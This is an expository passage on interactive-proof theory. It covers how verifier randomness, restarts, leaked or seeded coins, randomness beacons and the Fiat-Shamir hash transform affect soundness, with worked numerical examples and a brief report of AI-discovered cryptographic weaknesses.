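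The prover could also avoid rejection by describing a run that never ends, since the verifier can't count the steps. In most rounds the verifier therefore uses its own head as a timer instead of following a head of the imagined machine. It sends its head on random walks along the string until a rare outcome occurs, and rejects if the prover hasn't finished by then. The coins for the walks can be public, as long as the prover doesn't know whether the timer is running.

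With ten heads, for example, ten hidden coins per round can give each head a probability of 1/1024 and leave 99% of the rounds to the timer. An endless story then traps the verifier with probability below 1%. About 4,700 rounds reduce the chance of accepting a false story to 1%, regardless of the input's length.

Finite-state verifiers with a constant number of hidden coins and polynomially many public ones can check exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if they are allowed a small probability of running forever. *Finite state verifiers with constant randomness* (Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2011) showed that with a constant number of hidden coins and no public ones, they can check exactly the problems in NL. These are the problems where every "yes" answer has a written proof that a machine with logarithmic memory can check while reading it once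 from start to finish.

If the same constant number of coins is public, the verifier can check only regular languages, which it could also do without coins or a prover. There are only finitely many coin sequences, so a machine without coins can consider all of them and accept if most lead to acceptance. In Say and Yakaryılmaz's proof, this machine reads the conversation for each sequence in turn. Gezer and Say (2023) point out in *P has polynomial-time finite-state verifiers* that this isn't enough, because the prover could answer differently in two conversations whose coins have been the same so far, as if it knew the coins still to come. In their proof, the machine splits into parallel branches at each toss, so the prover has to give each answer before the branches separate.

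### A known answer among unknown ones

In proofs about learning, the verifier has limited data rather than limited memory. Suppose an unknown function $f$ assigns 0 or 1 to every string of $n$ bits. The verifier can only draw examples $(x, f(x))$ where $x$ is random, while the prover can look up $f$ at any string. The prover proposes a hypothesis and claims that no other hypothesis of a certain kind fits $f$ much better. The verifier can easily estimate how often the proposed hypothesis is wrong by testing it on random examples, but it is hard to check whether another hypothesis would do better.

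For several such problems, there is a test that would settle the matter if the verifier could look up $f$ at $q$ strings of its own choosing. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, show how to run the test without this ability, by asking the prover for the values. The prover may lie, so the verifier includes a question to which it already knows the answer:

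1. The prover sends its hypothesis, with a supporting proof if the test needs one.
2. The verifier draws a random example $(x,f(x))$ and a random position $j$ between 1 and $q$. It makes a list of $q$ questions with $x$ in position $j$, and chooses the other questions so that the list looks exactly like one from the original test.
3. It sends the list without any values, and the prover returns a value for each string.
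4. The verifier compares the answer in position $j$ with the value it knows. If they differ, it rejects the whole proof.
5. Otherwise it runs the original test on the prover's answers.

The verifier does this for $t=200\,q\ln(1/\delta)$ lists, where $\delta$ is the tolerated error, and sends them all together. It rejects if more than half of the tests reject.

To the prover, every position is equally likely to hold the known example. A list with at least one false answer therefore escapes detection with probability at most $1-1/q$, and the probability that $b$ such lists all escape is at most

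$$\left(1-\frac1q\right)^{b}\le e^{-b/q}.$$

If the prover lies in at least $q\ln(1/\delta)$ lists, its chance of escaping detection is at most $\delta$. If it lies in fewer, more than 99% of the tests run on true answers. Each of these tests rejects a false claim with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the majority almost certainly rejects. For $q=100$ and $\delta=1\%$, the verifier uses about 92,000 lists. A prover that lies in 461 of them has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection, and lies in so few lists affect far too few tests to change the majority.

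The bound holds against provers with unlimited computing power, because the list has the same distribution wherever the known example appears in it. This requires each question, taken alone, to have the same distribution as a random example. If the questions were only about strings that begin with 0, a random example beginning with 1 would stand out. The verifier must also be able to choose all its questions before it receives any answers. Gur and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle questions that depend on earlier answers.

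The verifier must keep the position $j$ hidden from the prover. A prover that knows $j$ can answer truthfully there and make up the other 99 answers. Even a prover that can only rule out one position can lie there without being caught, although whether one lie per list is enough to get a false claim accepted depends on the test.

The secret gives the verifier much of the benefit of looking up values itself. For functions that depend on only $k$ of the $n$ bits, the number of examples the verifier needs grows with $2^k$ but doesn't depend on $n$. Gur and colleagues also handle a class of shallow circuits known as AC⁰[2]. Learning these circuits from random examples without a prover would lead to much faster algorithms for finding an XOR rule in noisy data, a notoriously hard problem.

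Goldwasser and Sipser's method doesn't help, because the public hash would choose a string at which the verifier can't look up $f$. Drawing the random examples after the prover has answered doesn't help either, because with 100-bit strings a fresh example almost never matches one of the questions. Gur and colleagues have a different method that needs very few examples for any class of functions, but its honest prover needs unlimited computing power, whereas hiding an example keeps the honest prover's work manageable.

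### Public coins and public queries

A protocol with a hidden example convinces only the verifier that hid it. Anyone else has to either trust that this verifier didn't leak the example's position or run the protocol again with new questions. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, study what a prover can establish about learning by publishing a document that anyone can check.

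Some algorithms learn about a population by asking for averages, such as the share of patients with a certain symptom. Each answer may be off by up to $\tau$. When each query may depend on earlier answers, answering $k$ queries reliably takes a number of data points roughly proportional to $\sqrt{k}$. If all the queries are fixed beforehand, $\log k$ is enough. For a million queries, $\sqrt{k}$ is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14, leaving out constants and a factor of $1/\tau^2$ in both cases.

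If the algorithm tosses no coins, the prover publishes the result along with all $k$ answers. The verifier reruns the algorithm on these answers to recover the queries, then checks all the answers in one batch against its own data. Because it checks every answer, it doesn't need to hide its procedure. But $\log k$ data points are enough only if the queries don't depend on those data. A prover that knew the verifier's sample could adjust its answers slightly to steer the algorithm towards queries on which the sample is misleading. The verifier should therefore collect its data after the prover publishes the certificate, or keep the data secret.

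If the algorithm does toss coins, the verifier could hide its coins, its queries, or both. In a public-coin protocol, it tells the prover its coins at the start of each stage. In a public-query protocol, it tells the prover which averages it has requested from its own data source. A verifier can reveal that it asked about patients over 60 without revealing the coins that led it to ask.

Hiding the coins can matter because the prover may make small errors without penalty. Suppose an algorithm draws 100 random signs, asks the prover for 100 averages, and adds them up with those signs. Each answer passes the check if its error is at most $\tau$. If the prover doesn't know the signs, errors of size $\tau$ mostly cancel out, and the total is typically off by about $10\tau$. If it knows the signs, it can make every error push the total in the same direction, and the total is off by $100\tau$. The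 algorithm could prevent this by drawing the signs after the answers arrive, but not if its queries depend on the same coins, because it then has to draw them before it asks.

Ngo and Kim call a source of answers "public-state" if it may know the coins and "oblivious" if it doesn't. Their results for the different combinations are as follows:

| Coins | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Public | A published certificate, with statistical soundness |
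| Public | Public or private | An equivalent protocol with public coins and public queries. If it has few stages, the prover can turn it into a certificate with computational soundness. The original must work even with a public-state source. |
| Private | Public | An interactive protocol. For a plain algorithm, the original may rely on an oblivious source. |
| Private | Private | No general result |

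In the first three cases, the verifier needs only about $\log k$ data points. Once the coins are public, hiding the queries doesn't help, because the conversion reveals the queries without raising the soundness error. But an algorithm that depends on an oblivious source needs hidden coins even when its queries are public.

Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion is impractical for such an algorithm because it can vastly increase the honest prover's work. In Ngo and Kim's protocols, the honest prover does little more than run the original algorithm, but the verifier may still have a lot to do. For some learning problems, the verifier in any protocol with public queries and a public-state source must make a number of queries exponential in $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ (the VC dimension) measures how varied the possible hypotheses are.

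### Choosing before the answers arrive

In sum-check, or in the spot check of a document, the verifier can choose its challenge after the prover has committed. The palindrome checker has no room to store the recital, so it must choose a direction before the recital begins. The verifier with hidden examples knows only the values it drew earlier. Both are too weak to check every answer and must settle which ones they can check before they hear any. They are sound only as long as the prover doesn't know which answers those are.

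A verifier that relies on a hidden choice is more exposed to prediction than a public-coin verifier, because the choice stays in its memory from before the first answer until after the last, and the prover can use anything it learns about the choice in the meantime. By contrast, a prover gains nothing by predicting every query in one of Ngo and Kim's coin-free certificates, as long as it doesn't know the data on which the verifier will check the answers.

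## Theorems: a prover that can restart the verifier, read its memory or guess its seed

The soundness bounds so far assume that the verifier's coins are uniformly random, that the prover learns nothing about them before they are due, and that the verifier uses them only once. Real machines often violate these assumptions. Some smart cards cannot generate fresh random bits, and an operator can return a virtual machine to a saved state that includes its coins. Bitansky and Paneth give both as examples of machines open to restarts in *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique*.

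### Restarting with the same coins

*Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) defined soundness against a prover that can restart the verifier. The verifier's random tapes are drawn once and then stay the same. The prover runs as many sessions as it has time for, and picks a tape and a statement for each one. The verifier starts every session with no memory of earlier ones. The protocol is resettably sound if the probability that the verifier accepts a false statement in any of the sessions is negligible.

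The private-coin graph test fails this requirement. Suppose $G_0$ and $G_1$ are isomorphic and the verifier runs 20 rounds, stopping at the first wrong answer. The prover answers "$G_0$" in the first round. If the verifier continues, the answer was right. If it rejects, the right answer was $G_1$, so the prover restarts the verifier, receives the same graph $H$, and answers "$G_1$". It finds each later answer the same way. This takes ten restarts on average and never more than 20. If the verifier drew fresh coins after each restart, the prover would need about a million attempts.

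Announcing the verdict only after the last round would stop this attack, since the prover would no longer learn which answer was wrong. But the prover can also change the statement. It first submits a graph with no lines and a graph with one line, on the same number of points as the real pair. These two are not isomorphic, so the statement is true, and the prover can tell which graph the verifier chose by checking whether $H$ has a line. It answers all 20 rounds correctly and learns all 20 coins. It then needs to restart the verifier only once, submit the isomorphic pair, and repeat the same 20 answers.

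Public coins don't prevent this kind of attack. In the sum-check example modulo 101, the prover can send any line that passes the first check, see the challenge 10, restart the verifier, and send the forged line $59+89X$.

A verifier is safe from restarts if it could announce its coins at the start without losing soundness. This is true of the set-size protocol for graph non-isomorphism when the graphs are fixed first, but a prover that chooses the graphs after seeing the coins might find a false statement that passes. The verifier can prevent this by repeating the test until the error is so small that one set of coins very probably works for every statement of a given size. For example, there are $2^{190}$ graphs on 20 numbered points, which gives $2^{380}$ pairs. About 40,000 runs of the test bring the error for each pair below $2^{-420}$. The probability that the coins fail for any isomorphic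 pair is then below $2^{-40}$, and the verifier can use the same coins indefinitely for graphs of this size.

This works for any statement with a two-message public-coin proof, but little more is possible against provers with unlimited computing power. Barak and colleagues proved that resettably sound proofs exist only for statements in NP/poly, a class slightly larger than NP, in which the checker also gets one fixed piece of advice for each input length. The idea is that the verifier's random tape holds a limited amount of randomness, and every informative session uses some of it up. The prover keeps running sessions that each rule out at least 1% of the tapes still possible, until it can find no more. With 1,000 coins, it can run at most about 69,000 such sessions. It can then largely predict the verifier's behaviour in any further session, so the protocol is almost as weak as one without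 coins.

### Challenges from a secret key

Barak and colleagues give a simple way to protect public-coin protocols against provers with limited computing power. The verifier keeps a secret key $k$ and computes each challenge as $f_k(\text{transcript so far})$, where $f_k$ is a pseudorandom function, meaning that no efficient program without the key can tell its values from random ones. A prover that restarts the verifier and repeats its messages gets the same challenges, but if it changes a message, the new challenge is unrelated to the old one. In the example modulo 101, a prover that sees the challenge 10, restarts the verifier and sends the line $59+89X$ will almost certainly get a different challenge.

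Each restart still gives the prover another attempt. Suppose it sends $m$ messages in total, in a protocol with $c$ rounds, and succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$. Barak and colleagues showed that an ordinary prover, which can't restart anything, could then succeed with probability at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{m^{c}}.$$

The argument assumes truly random challenges, and using a pseudorandom function instead changes the result only negligibly. The ordinary prover runs the restarting prover on its own machine and simulates the verifier by tossing coins. It guesses in advance which $c$ of the $m$ messages will make up the successful session, and forwards only those to the real verifier. The protocol must be public-coin, because otherwise the ordinary prover couldn't easily generate verifier messages consistent with the conversation.

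With three rounds and 1,000 messages, restarts multiply the soundness error by at most $10^9$, which a designer can allow for. With 20 rounds the factor is $10^{60}$ and the bound is useless. Some protocols do fail with that many rounds. In the public-coin protocol for graph isomorphism, a cheating prover has to guess each coin before it sends $H$. With the keyed function, it can work through the rounds one at a time. After a wrong guess, it restarts the verifier, repeats its earlier messages to return to the same point, and tries another $H$. This takes about two attempts per round, or 20 restarts for all 20 rounds. If it has to send all 20 graphs in one message and then receives all 20 coins together, it needs about a million attempts.

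Sum-check tolerates restarts far better than the general bound suggests. With polynomials of degree 2 and $2^{61}$ possible challenges, each new message lets a cheating prover escape detection with probability at most $2/2^{61}$, so a prover that sends 1,000 messages succeeds with probability at most about $2^{-50}$, regardless of the number of rounds. Restarts help a prover more when it needs many fairly likely challenges that it can collect separately than when it needs a single very unlikely one, as in sum-check.

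The usual proof that a pseudorandom function is good enough shows that if a prover cheated more often against $f_k$ than against truly random challenges, its success could be used to distinguish the two. This requires an efficient test for whether the prover has cheated. Such a test may not exist here, because the prover chooses its statements during the attack and it may be infeasible to tell whether a statement that the verifier accepted was false. Barak and colleagues therefore start from arguments of knowledge, in which anyone who can convince the verifier must in effect possess a written proof. Their test tries to extract that proof instead of deciding whether the statement is false.

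### Restarts and zero knowledge

A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. The usual way to show this is to construct a simulator, a program that produces realistic conversations without the prover's help. The simulator for graph isomorphism, for example, restarts a round when it guesses the verifier's challenge wrong.

A black-box simulator sends the verifier messages and rewinds it, without looking at its program. A prover that can restart the verifier can do the same to a real verifier. Barak and colleagues deduced that if a protocol is resettably sound and has a black-box simulator, the verifier could decide whether the statement is true without the prover, by running the simulator against itself. The simulator produces an accepted conversation if the statement is true, and resettable soundness prevents it from doing so if the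 statement is false.

Restart-proof (resettably sound) zero knowledge for harder statements therefore needs a simulator that reads the verifier's code. Boaz Barak had just constructed the first such simulator, and he and his colleagues used it to build resettably sound zero-knowledge arguments for every statement in NP, with a constant number of rounds. Their result assumes that there are hash functions for which no efficient program can find two inputs with the same output. They also showed that resettably sound zero-knowledge *proofs*, which must resist provers with unlimited computing power, exist only for statements in P/poly, which small circuits can decide without a prover.

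Bitansky and Paneth's own protocol remains sound when the prover can restart the verifier, but not when it can read the verifier's code with the secret inside. The verifier picks a secret $k$ and commits to it. The prover may then learn the value of a function $g_k$ at one input of its choice, after which it must show that either the statement is true or it knows $k$. Restarts let it learn the function at many inputs, but Bitansky and Paneth chose a family of functions for which no number of values reveals $k$ to an efficient program. However, anyone who has a program that computes $g_k$, even a scrambled one, can efficiently extract $k$ from it. The simulator relies on this, and a cheating prover with a copy of the running verifier, including its secret, could do the same. The verifier therefore can't protect $k$ by scrambling its program first.

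### Leaked bits

A prover may also learn part of what is in the verifier's memory. Suppose a protocol has soundness error $s$, and a prover that receives a $d$-bit hint about the verifier's coins cheats with probability $s'$. A prover without the hint can choose $d$ bits at random and act as if they were the hint. It chooses correctly with probability $2^{-d}$, whatever the coins are, so it cheats with probability at least $2^{-d}s'$. No prover without a hint can exceed $s$, and therefore

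$$s' \le 2^{d}\,s.$$

The hint can be any function of the coins, even one the prover designs, and it can arrive in pieces during the conversation as long as the pieces add up to $d$ bits. The bound also holds for arguments, because guessing a few bits takes almost no computation.

Poor-quality coins have the same effect. The min-entropy of a random string is $k$ bits if its most likely value has probability $2^{-k}$. If the verifier's $n$ coins have min-entropy of only $n-d$ bits, every coin sequence has probability at most $2^{-(n-d)}$, which is $2^d$ times its probability with fair coins. Any cheating strategy succeeds on at most a fraction $s$ of all sequences, so it succeeds with probability at most $2^d s$, even if the prover knows exactly how the coins are biased.

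For sum-check with ten variables, polynomials of degree 2 and a field of size $2^{61}$, the soundness error is at most $20/2^{61}$, or about $2^{-56.7}$. If the prover learns 30 bits about the coins, the bound rises to about $2^{-26.7}$, roughly one in 107 million. If it learns 57 bits, the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out, even though the verifier tosses 610 coins and the prover still lacks 553 bits of information about them.

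The damage from a leak depends on what it contains. If the prover learns 30 of the 61 bits of the first challenge, $2^{31}$ possibilities remain. It can choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at two of them, so it succeeds about once in $2^{30}$ attempts. The prover does better if it prepares $2^{30}$ complete plans for cheating, each of which would succeed against different challenges, and the leak identifies which plan to use. This raises its chance of success tenfold, almost to the bound.

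The bound matters most when the original error is large. In the spot check of 1,000 passages, a lying prover with 100 false passages escapes 50 random checks with probability 0.45%. Suppose it prepares 256 versions of the document, with the false passages in different random places, and receives an 8-bit hint identifying which version will escape, if any does. Its chance of escaping is then about 68%. To stay safe against $d$ leaked bits, a designer has to start with an error $2^d$ times smaller than the error they will accept. This is easy in sum-check, but a spot check needs many more checks to achieve it.

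### A verifier with nothing to leak

Public-coin protocols avoid the problem if the verifier tosses each coin only when needed. The prover can then read the verifier's whole memory after every message without improving its chances of cheating, because it could already compute everything stored there.

Whether a leak of the verifier's memory breaks soundness depends on how the verifier is built as well as on the protocol. A verifier may draw all its challenges at the start and store them, or store a seed from which it will compute them. In both cases its memory determines its future challenges, so a leak can break soundness even though the protocol is public-coin.

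The keyed function that protects against restarts also fails if the prover can read the key. Bitansky and Paneth point out that any protocol that withstands restarts in this way must have private coins, since the verifier needs its secret key. A prover that reads the key can compute the challenge for any message it might send, and can search for one whose challenge it can answer without restarting the verifier. If the challenge is a public hash of the transcript, every prover can do this. A verifier with fresh coins has no key to read, but the prover gets another attempt each time it returns the verifier to an earlier state, as with the keyed function. Restarts are then harmless only if their number is small compared with the inverse of the soundness error, and if the prover can't keep a success in one round while retrying the next.

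### Guessing the seed

Most software doesn't toss coins but computes them from a seed. Language models that sample their words usually get their randomness this way too.

Suppose a sum-check verifier computes its ten challenges from a 32-bit seed, which has $2^{32}$ possible values, about 4.3 billion. The prover makes a false claim, sends any polynomial that passes the first check, and receives the first challenge. It then runs the generator on every possible seed until the output matches that challenge. At ten million seeds per second, this takes at most about seven minutes. The challenge has 61 bits, so the chance that some wrong seed also matches is only about $2^{-29}$. The prover now knows the other nine challenges. Not knowing the first one in advance doesn't stop the attack, because the false claim carries over to the second round, where the prover sends a polynomial that agrees with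 the true one at the second challenge.

The graph test fails even sooner, from the first round on, because the verifier sends $H$ before the prover has to answer. The prover can search for the seed that produces $H$ and work out from it which graph the verifier chose.

Each extra bit in the seed doubles the number of seeds a prover may have to try. At a trillion seeds per second, trying them all takes about seven months for a 64-bit seed and about $10^{19}$ years for a 128-bit seed. But a long seed helps only if the prover has no faster method than trying every seed. Some simple generators compute the number after $x$ as $ax+c$ modulo $N$. If a verifier uses the whole number as its challenge, the prover can compute the next challenge from the current one, however long the seed is.

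Cryptographers therefore require a pseudorandom generator, meaning one whose output no efficient program can tell from true coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Such a generator keeps a protocol sound against efficient provers. If an efficient prover succeeded in cheating noticeably more often against the seeded verifier than against a verifier with real coins, an efficient program could tell the generator's output from real coins by running the prover with the verifier and checking for false acceptances.

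An unlimited prover can still try every seed, so the protocol has only computational soundness. Sum-check with truly random coins is secure against any prover, however capable, while the seeded version is secure as long as the prover doesn't find a good enough attack on the generator.

### What AI has found in cryptography

AI models made progress on attacks of this general kind in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results from its model Claude Mythos Preview. The first seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The second speeds up an existing attack on a version of the cipher AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Many pseudorandom generators are based on AES, but the result doesn't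 threaten the full cipher.

The findings announced in December are more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies, each team using its own unreleased models, had come across flaws in cryptography used on the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and have always been there. They don't affect the new standards that NIST, the US standards agency, has issued to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

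The statement names no algorithm and doesn't mention random generators. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the US National Security Agency's December 2 advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes the agency's instructions to record which algorithms each system uses for key establishment, signatures and certificates. These are uses of public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Seeded generators normally use hash functions or ciphers like AES. A generator built on elliptic curves might be at risk, but few programs use one.

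The published findings therefore don't show how a prover could predict a well-designed generator with a long secret seed. Such generators also need weaker assumptions than most of cryptography. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on two bleak possibilities. AI could undermine every hard problem cryptographers rely on, or we could live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world with one-way functions but no public-key cryptography. Only the first would rule out secure generators, because any one-way function is enough to build one.

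Some protocols in this section would be affected sooner. For example, Bitansky and Paneth's protocol relies on oblivious transfer, which lets one party receive one of two messages without revealing which. Practical versions of oblivious transfer generally use public-key methods.

The public record may still understate what a prover can do. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs and the government had been discussing the work privately since the summer. An argument is sound only if the actual prover can't break the assumption, and a prover that had found an attack on a generator could use it without telling anyone. In a short protocol, the verifier can easily avoid the assumption by taking its random bits from a physical source. Sum-check with ten variables needs 610 bits.

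### Better sources of coins

A physical generator measures something unpredictable, such as electrical noise in a circuit, but its raw bits are usually somewhat biased. Suppose each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.6. The most likely 61-bit challenge then has probability $0.6^{61}$, or about $2^{-45}$, so each challenge has 16 bits less min-entropy than a uniform one. Over ten challenges the shortfall is 160 bits, and the general bound guarantees nothing. Sum-check has a tighter bound because the prover needs a lucky challenge in only one round. Each of the ten rounds has at most two lucky challenges, so the soundness error is at most $20\times0.6^{61}$, about $2^{-40.6}$.

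John von Neumann found a way to remove such a bias completely. The verifier takes the bits in pairs, reads 01 as heads and 10 as tails, and discards 00 and 11. The resulting coin is fair because 01 and 10 each have probability 0.24, and each toss uses about four raw bits. This works only if the raw bits are independent and the bias stays the same.

No test of a generator's output can prove that the output is unpredictable. A device that secretly expands a seed known to its manufacturer would pass the same statistical tests as real noise. Even if the verifier trusts its own device, other people have no reason to.

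A randomness beacon addresses the second problem. It is a public service that publishes a new random string at regular times, which no one should be able to predict. A prover publishes its message, or a commitment to it, before a given time, and the next string provides the challenge. Anyone can later check that the prover published first. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using trusted public randomness in this way. Its protocols let the developer of an AI model prove that it trained the model with differential privacy, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one person in the training data. With public randomness, anyone can verify this from the transcript, without access to the data or the model.

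Beacons suit public-coin protocols, but they are useless for a verifier that has to hide its choices, such as the one that checks palindromes, unless it combines the public string with a secret of its own. The protocol must also fix in advance which string the verifier will use. If a beacon publishes once a minute and the prover can pick any string from a whole day, the prover gets 1,440 attempts at a single challenge, which helps it about as much as 10.5 leaked bits.

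The operator of a beacon may see each string before anyone else, and could pass it to the prover. To avoid depending on one operator, a verifier can XOR strings from several sources. The result is uniformly random if at least one string is uniformly random and independent of the others. A source that sees the other strings before publishing its own can choose the result, so all sources should commit to their strings before any are revealed.

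A dishonest source can still withhold its string if the total would not help the prover. If the others then continue without it, the source has chosen between two totals. Each total still contains the honest source's string and is random, so for a single challenge this at most doubles the prover's chance of cheating successfully. If $k$ dishonest sources work together, they can choose among $2^k$ totals, and the soundness error grows by at most a factor of $2^k$, the same as for a leak of $k$ bits.

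## Theorems: challenges computed by a public hash function

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing the live verifier with a public hash function. The prover computes each challenge by hashing everything it has written so far, then publishes the finished transcript for anyone to check. Unlike the function that computes challenges from the transcript to protect a verifier against restarts, this hash has no secret key, so the prover can compute any challenge at any time.

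In a protocol with three messages, the prover sends a first message $\alpha$, the verifier replies with random coins $\beta$, and the prover finishes with an answer $\gamma$. Holmgren, Lombardi and Rothblum (2021), in *Fiat-Shamir via List-Recoverable Codes*, describe the transformed version, which for a statement $x$ and a hash function $h$ goes like this:

1. The prover chooses $\alpha$.
2. It computes $\beta=h(x,\alpha)$.
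3. It works out $\gamma$ as it would in a live conversation, and publishes $(\alpha,\beta,\gamma)$.
4. A reader recomputes the hash, checks that it equals $\beta$, and applies the original verifier's final test.

For example, to prove that two graphs $G_0$ and $G_1$ are isomorphic, the prover can run 128 copies of the graph isomorphism protocol in parallel. It randomly renumbers the vertices of $G_1$ 128 times, then hashes the new graphs together with $G_0$ and $G_1$ to get 128 bits, one for each new graph. Each bit determines whether the prover reveals the renumbering that turns $G_0$ into that new graph or the one that turns $G_1$ into it.

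The transform needs public coins. A hash value can replace a random string that the verifier would have revealed anyway, but not one that must stay secret, because the prover can compute the hash too. In the graph non-isomorphism test, the prover would compute the verifier's coin along with $H$ and pass every time.

The prover still can't see a challenge before choosing $\alpha$, because the challenge depends on $\alpha$. But it can compute the challenge, discard $\alpha$ and try another. A live verifier would see each failed attempt as a rejected proof. With a hash, the prover makes its attempts privately, and readers see only the one that worked.

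### The price of unlimited attempts

The usual analysis treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function whose values are truly random and which nobody can learn except by asking for them one at a time. Suppose the statement is false and, whatever $\alpha$ the prover sends, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the possible challenges have an answer that the verifier would accept. Each new $\alpha$ gets a fresh random challenge, so each attempt succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. After $Q$ hash evaluations the prover has succeeded with probability at most about

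$$Q\,\varepsilon.$$

The same bound holds for arguments, where acceptable answers may exist for every challenge but are hard to find. *How hard are verifiable delay functions?* (2022) states the general lemma that a prover that forges a proof with probability $p$ after $q$ hash queries can be turned into one that cheats a live verifier with probability $p/q^k$, where $k$ is the number of rounds. The reasoning is the same as for restarts, with hash queries replacing the messages sent to a restarted verifier.

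A soundness error of $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion, is small enough for a live verifier. But a prover that can evaluate the hash $2^{50}$ times can expect about a thousand forgeries, and at a billion evaluations per second, the first takes around 18 minutes. With an error of $2^{-128}$, even $2^{80}$ evaluations give only a $2^{-48}$ chance of a forgery, and they would take a million machines running at that speed 38 years.

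So the transform turns a proof into an argument. Most false statements have documents that would pass, and the guarantee is only that finding one takes too much work. A quantum computer can find one faster. *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0* (2020) puts the soundness loss at a factor of about $Q^{2n}$ for $n$ challenges and $Q$ hash evaluations, and gives protocols that lose that much. With one challenge and an error of $2^{-128}$, a quantum prover can therefore reach a success probability of about $2^{-48}$ after $2^{40}$ evaluations.

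In this model, a prover can gain an advantage only by making more attempts. With a real hash function, it may find a better strategy than trying inputs at random.

### Several challenges in a row

In a protocol with more rounds, the prover computes each challenge by hashing the whole transcript so far, and the loss in soundness can be far greater than a factor of $Q$. In the graph isomorphism protocol with 128 sequential rounds, a prover cheating against a live verifier succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$. When a hash computes the challenges, the prover can retry each round until it passes before moving to the next, as it can by restarting a verifier that uses a keyed function, and about 256 hash evaluations are usually enough. Holmgren and colleagues point out that no hash function prevents this, not even a random oracle.

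These theorems cover only protocols with round-by-round soundness. In such a protocol, every conversation, finished or not, can be labelled "accepting" or "rejecting" so that three conditions hold. A conversation about a false statement starts out as rejecting. If a conversation is labelled rejecting, then whatever the prover sends next, the verifier's coins change the label to accepting with only negligible probability. The verifier rejects every complete conversation that is labelled rejecting. The labels don't have to be efficiently computable.

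Sum-check has this property because a conversation counts as rejecting while the prover's current claim is false. Each hash evaluation helps the prover as much as a restart does. With polynomials of degree 2 and $2^{61}$ possible challenges, $2^{50}$ evaluations can raise the prover's chance of success to about one in a thousand, so a field large enough for a live verifier is too small when a hash function computes the challenges. With $2^{128}$ possible challenges, $2^{80}$ evaluations can raise that chance to only about $2^{-47}$.

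Attema, Fehr and Klooss (2022), in *Fiat-Shamir transformation of multi-round interactive proofs*, found another large class with only a linear loss. In these "special-sound" protocols, a few accepted conversations that begin the same way but continue with different challenges are enough to work out a written proof of the statement. For them, the probability of passing without having such a written proof grows in proportion to $Q$, instead of $Q^{\mu}$ for $\mu$ challenges. But running $t$ copies of such a protocol in parallel, the normal way to reduce its error, can bring most of the loss back. Attema and colleagues give an attack that multiplies the cheat's chance by about

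$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{Q^{\mu}}{\mu^{\mu+t}}.$$

Suppose a protocol has four challenges, and each has a 1/256 chance of letting a false claim through. One copy then has an error of about $2^{-6}$, and 16 copies have an error of about $2^{-96}$. The forger splits the copies into four groups. It varies its first message until the first challenge lets the false claim through in all of copies 1 to 4, which takes about $2^{32}$ attempts, and keeps that message. It then does the same for copies 5 to 8 at the second challenge, and so on. The total is about $2^{34}$ hash evaluations, which take 17 seconds at a billion per second.

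### A protocol that accepts a correct prediction

All of this assumes a random oracle. The strongest evidence that the assumption can fail comes from the zero-knowledge protocol whose simulator reads the verifier's code. In Barak (2008), in *How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier*, the simplest version runs as follows, for a statement $x$ and a length $n$:

1. The prover sends a commitment $z$. An honest prover commits to a string of zeros.
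2. The verifier sends $n$ random bits $r$.
3. The prover shows that at least one of two things is true: $x$ holds, or $z$ is a commitment to a program that outputs $r$ when given $z$ as input. It does this without revealing which of the two it has relied on.

The second option is harmless when the protocol is run interactively, even though a prover that predicts the verifier's message doesn't need a true statement. The commitment fits only one program, and that program has only one output on $z$. This output is fixed before the verifier tosses its coins, so the coins produce it with probability at most $2^{-n}$, regardless of the prover's computing power.

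Barak also describes a variant of the first two steps with no commitment. The verifier sends a long random string, and the second option is that some program less than half as long as the string prints it within a time limit. There are fewer than $2^{3000}$ programs shorter than 3,000 bits, so the chance that any of them prints the verifier's random 6,000-bit string is at most one in $2^{3000}$.

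The option exists for the simulator, which has no witness for $x$. The simulator has the verifier's program and chooses the verifier's coins. It commits to the program with the coins written in, so the program's output on $z$ is exactly the message the verifier sends. A real prover could do the same if it had both the verifier's source code and the seed for the coins. The source code alone isn't enough, because it doesn't contain coins that the verifier hasn't tossed yet.

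When a public hash function replaces the verifier, the challenge is $r=h(x,z)$, and everyone has the program for $h$. The forger writes a program that computes $h(x,z)$ on input $z$, then commits to that program and uses the commitment as $z$. The program outputs the right challenge whatever $z$ turns out to be, so the second option is true, and the forger can prove it by following the honest instructions for step 3. The challenges in step 3 also come from the hash, but an honest proof of a true claim works for all of them. The forger can do this for any false $x$ on the first attempt, whatever the challenge length.

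In the simplest version, the committed program can have at most $3n$ bits, which may be too few for a hash function. In Barak's full protocol, the prover therefore commits to a short fingerprint of the program, so the program can be as long as necessary. This version is not statistically sound, because many programs share a fingerprint and an unlimited prover could wait for $r$ and then look for a program that fits. An efficient prover that did this for two different values of $r$ would have found two programs with the same fingerprint. Barak assumes this is infeasible, so the full protocol is an argument, sound only against efficient provers.

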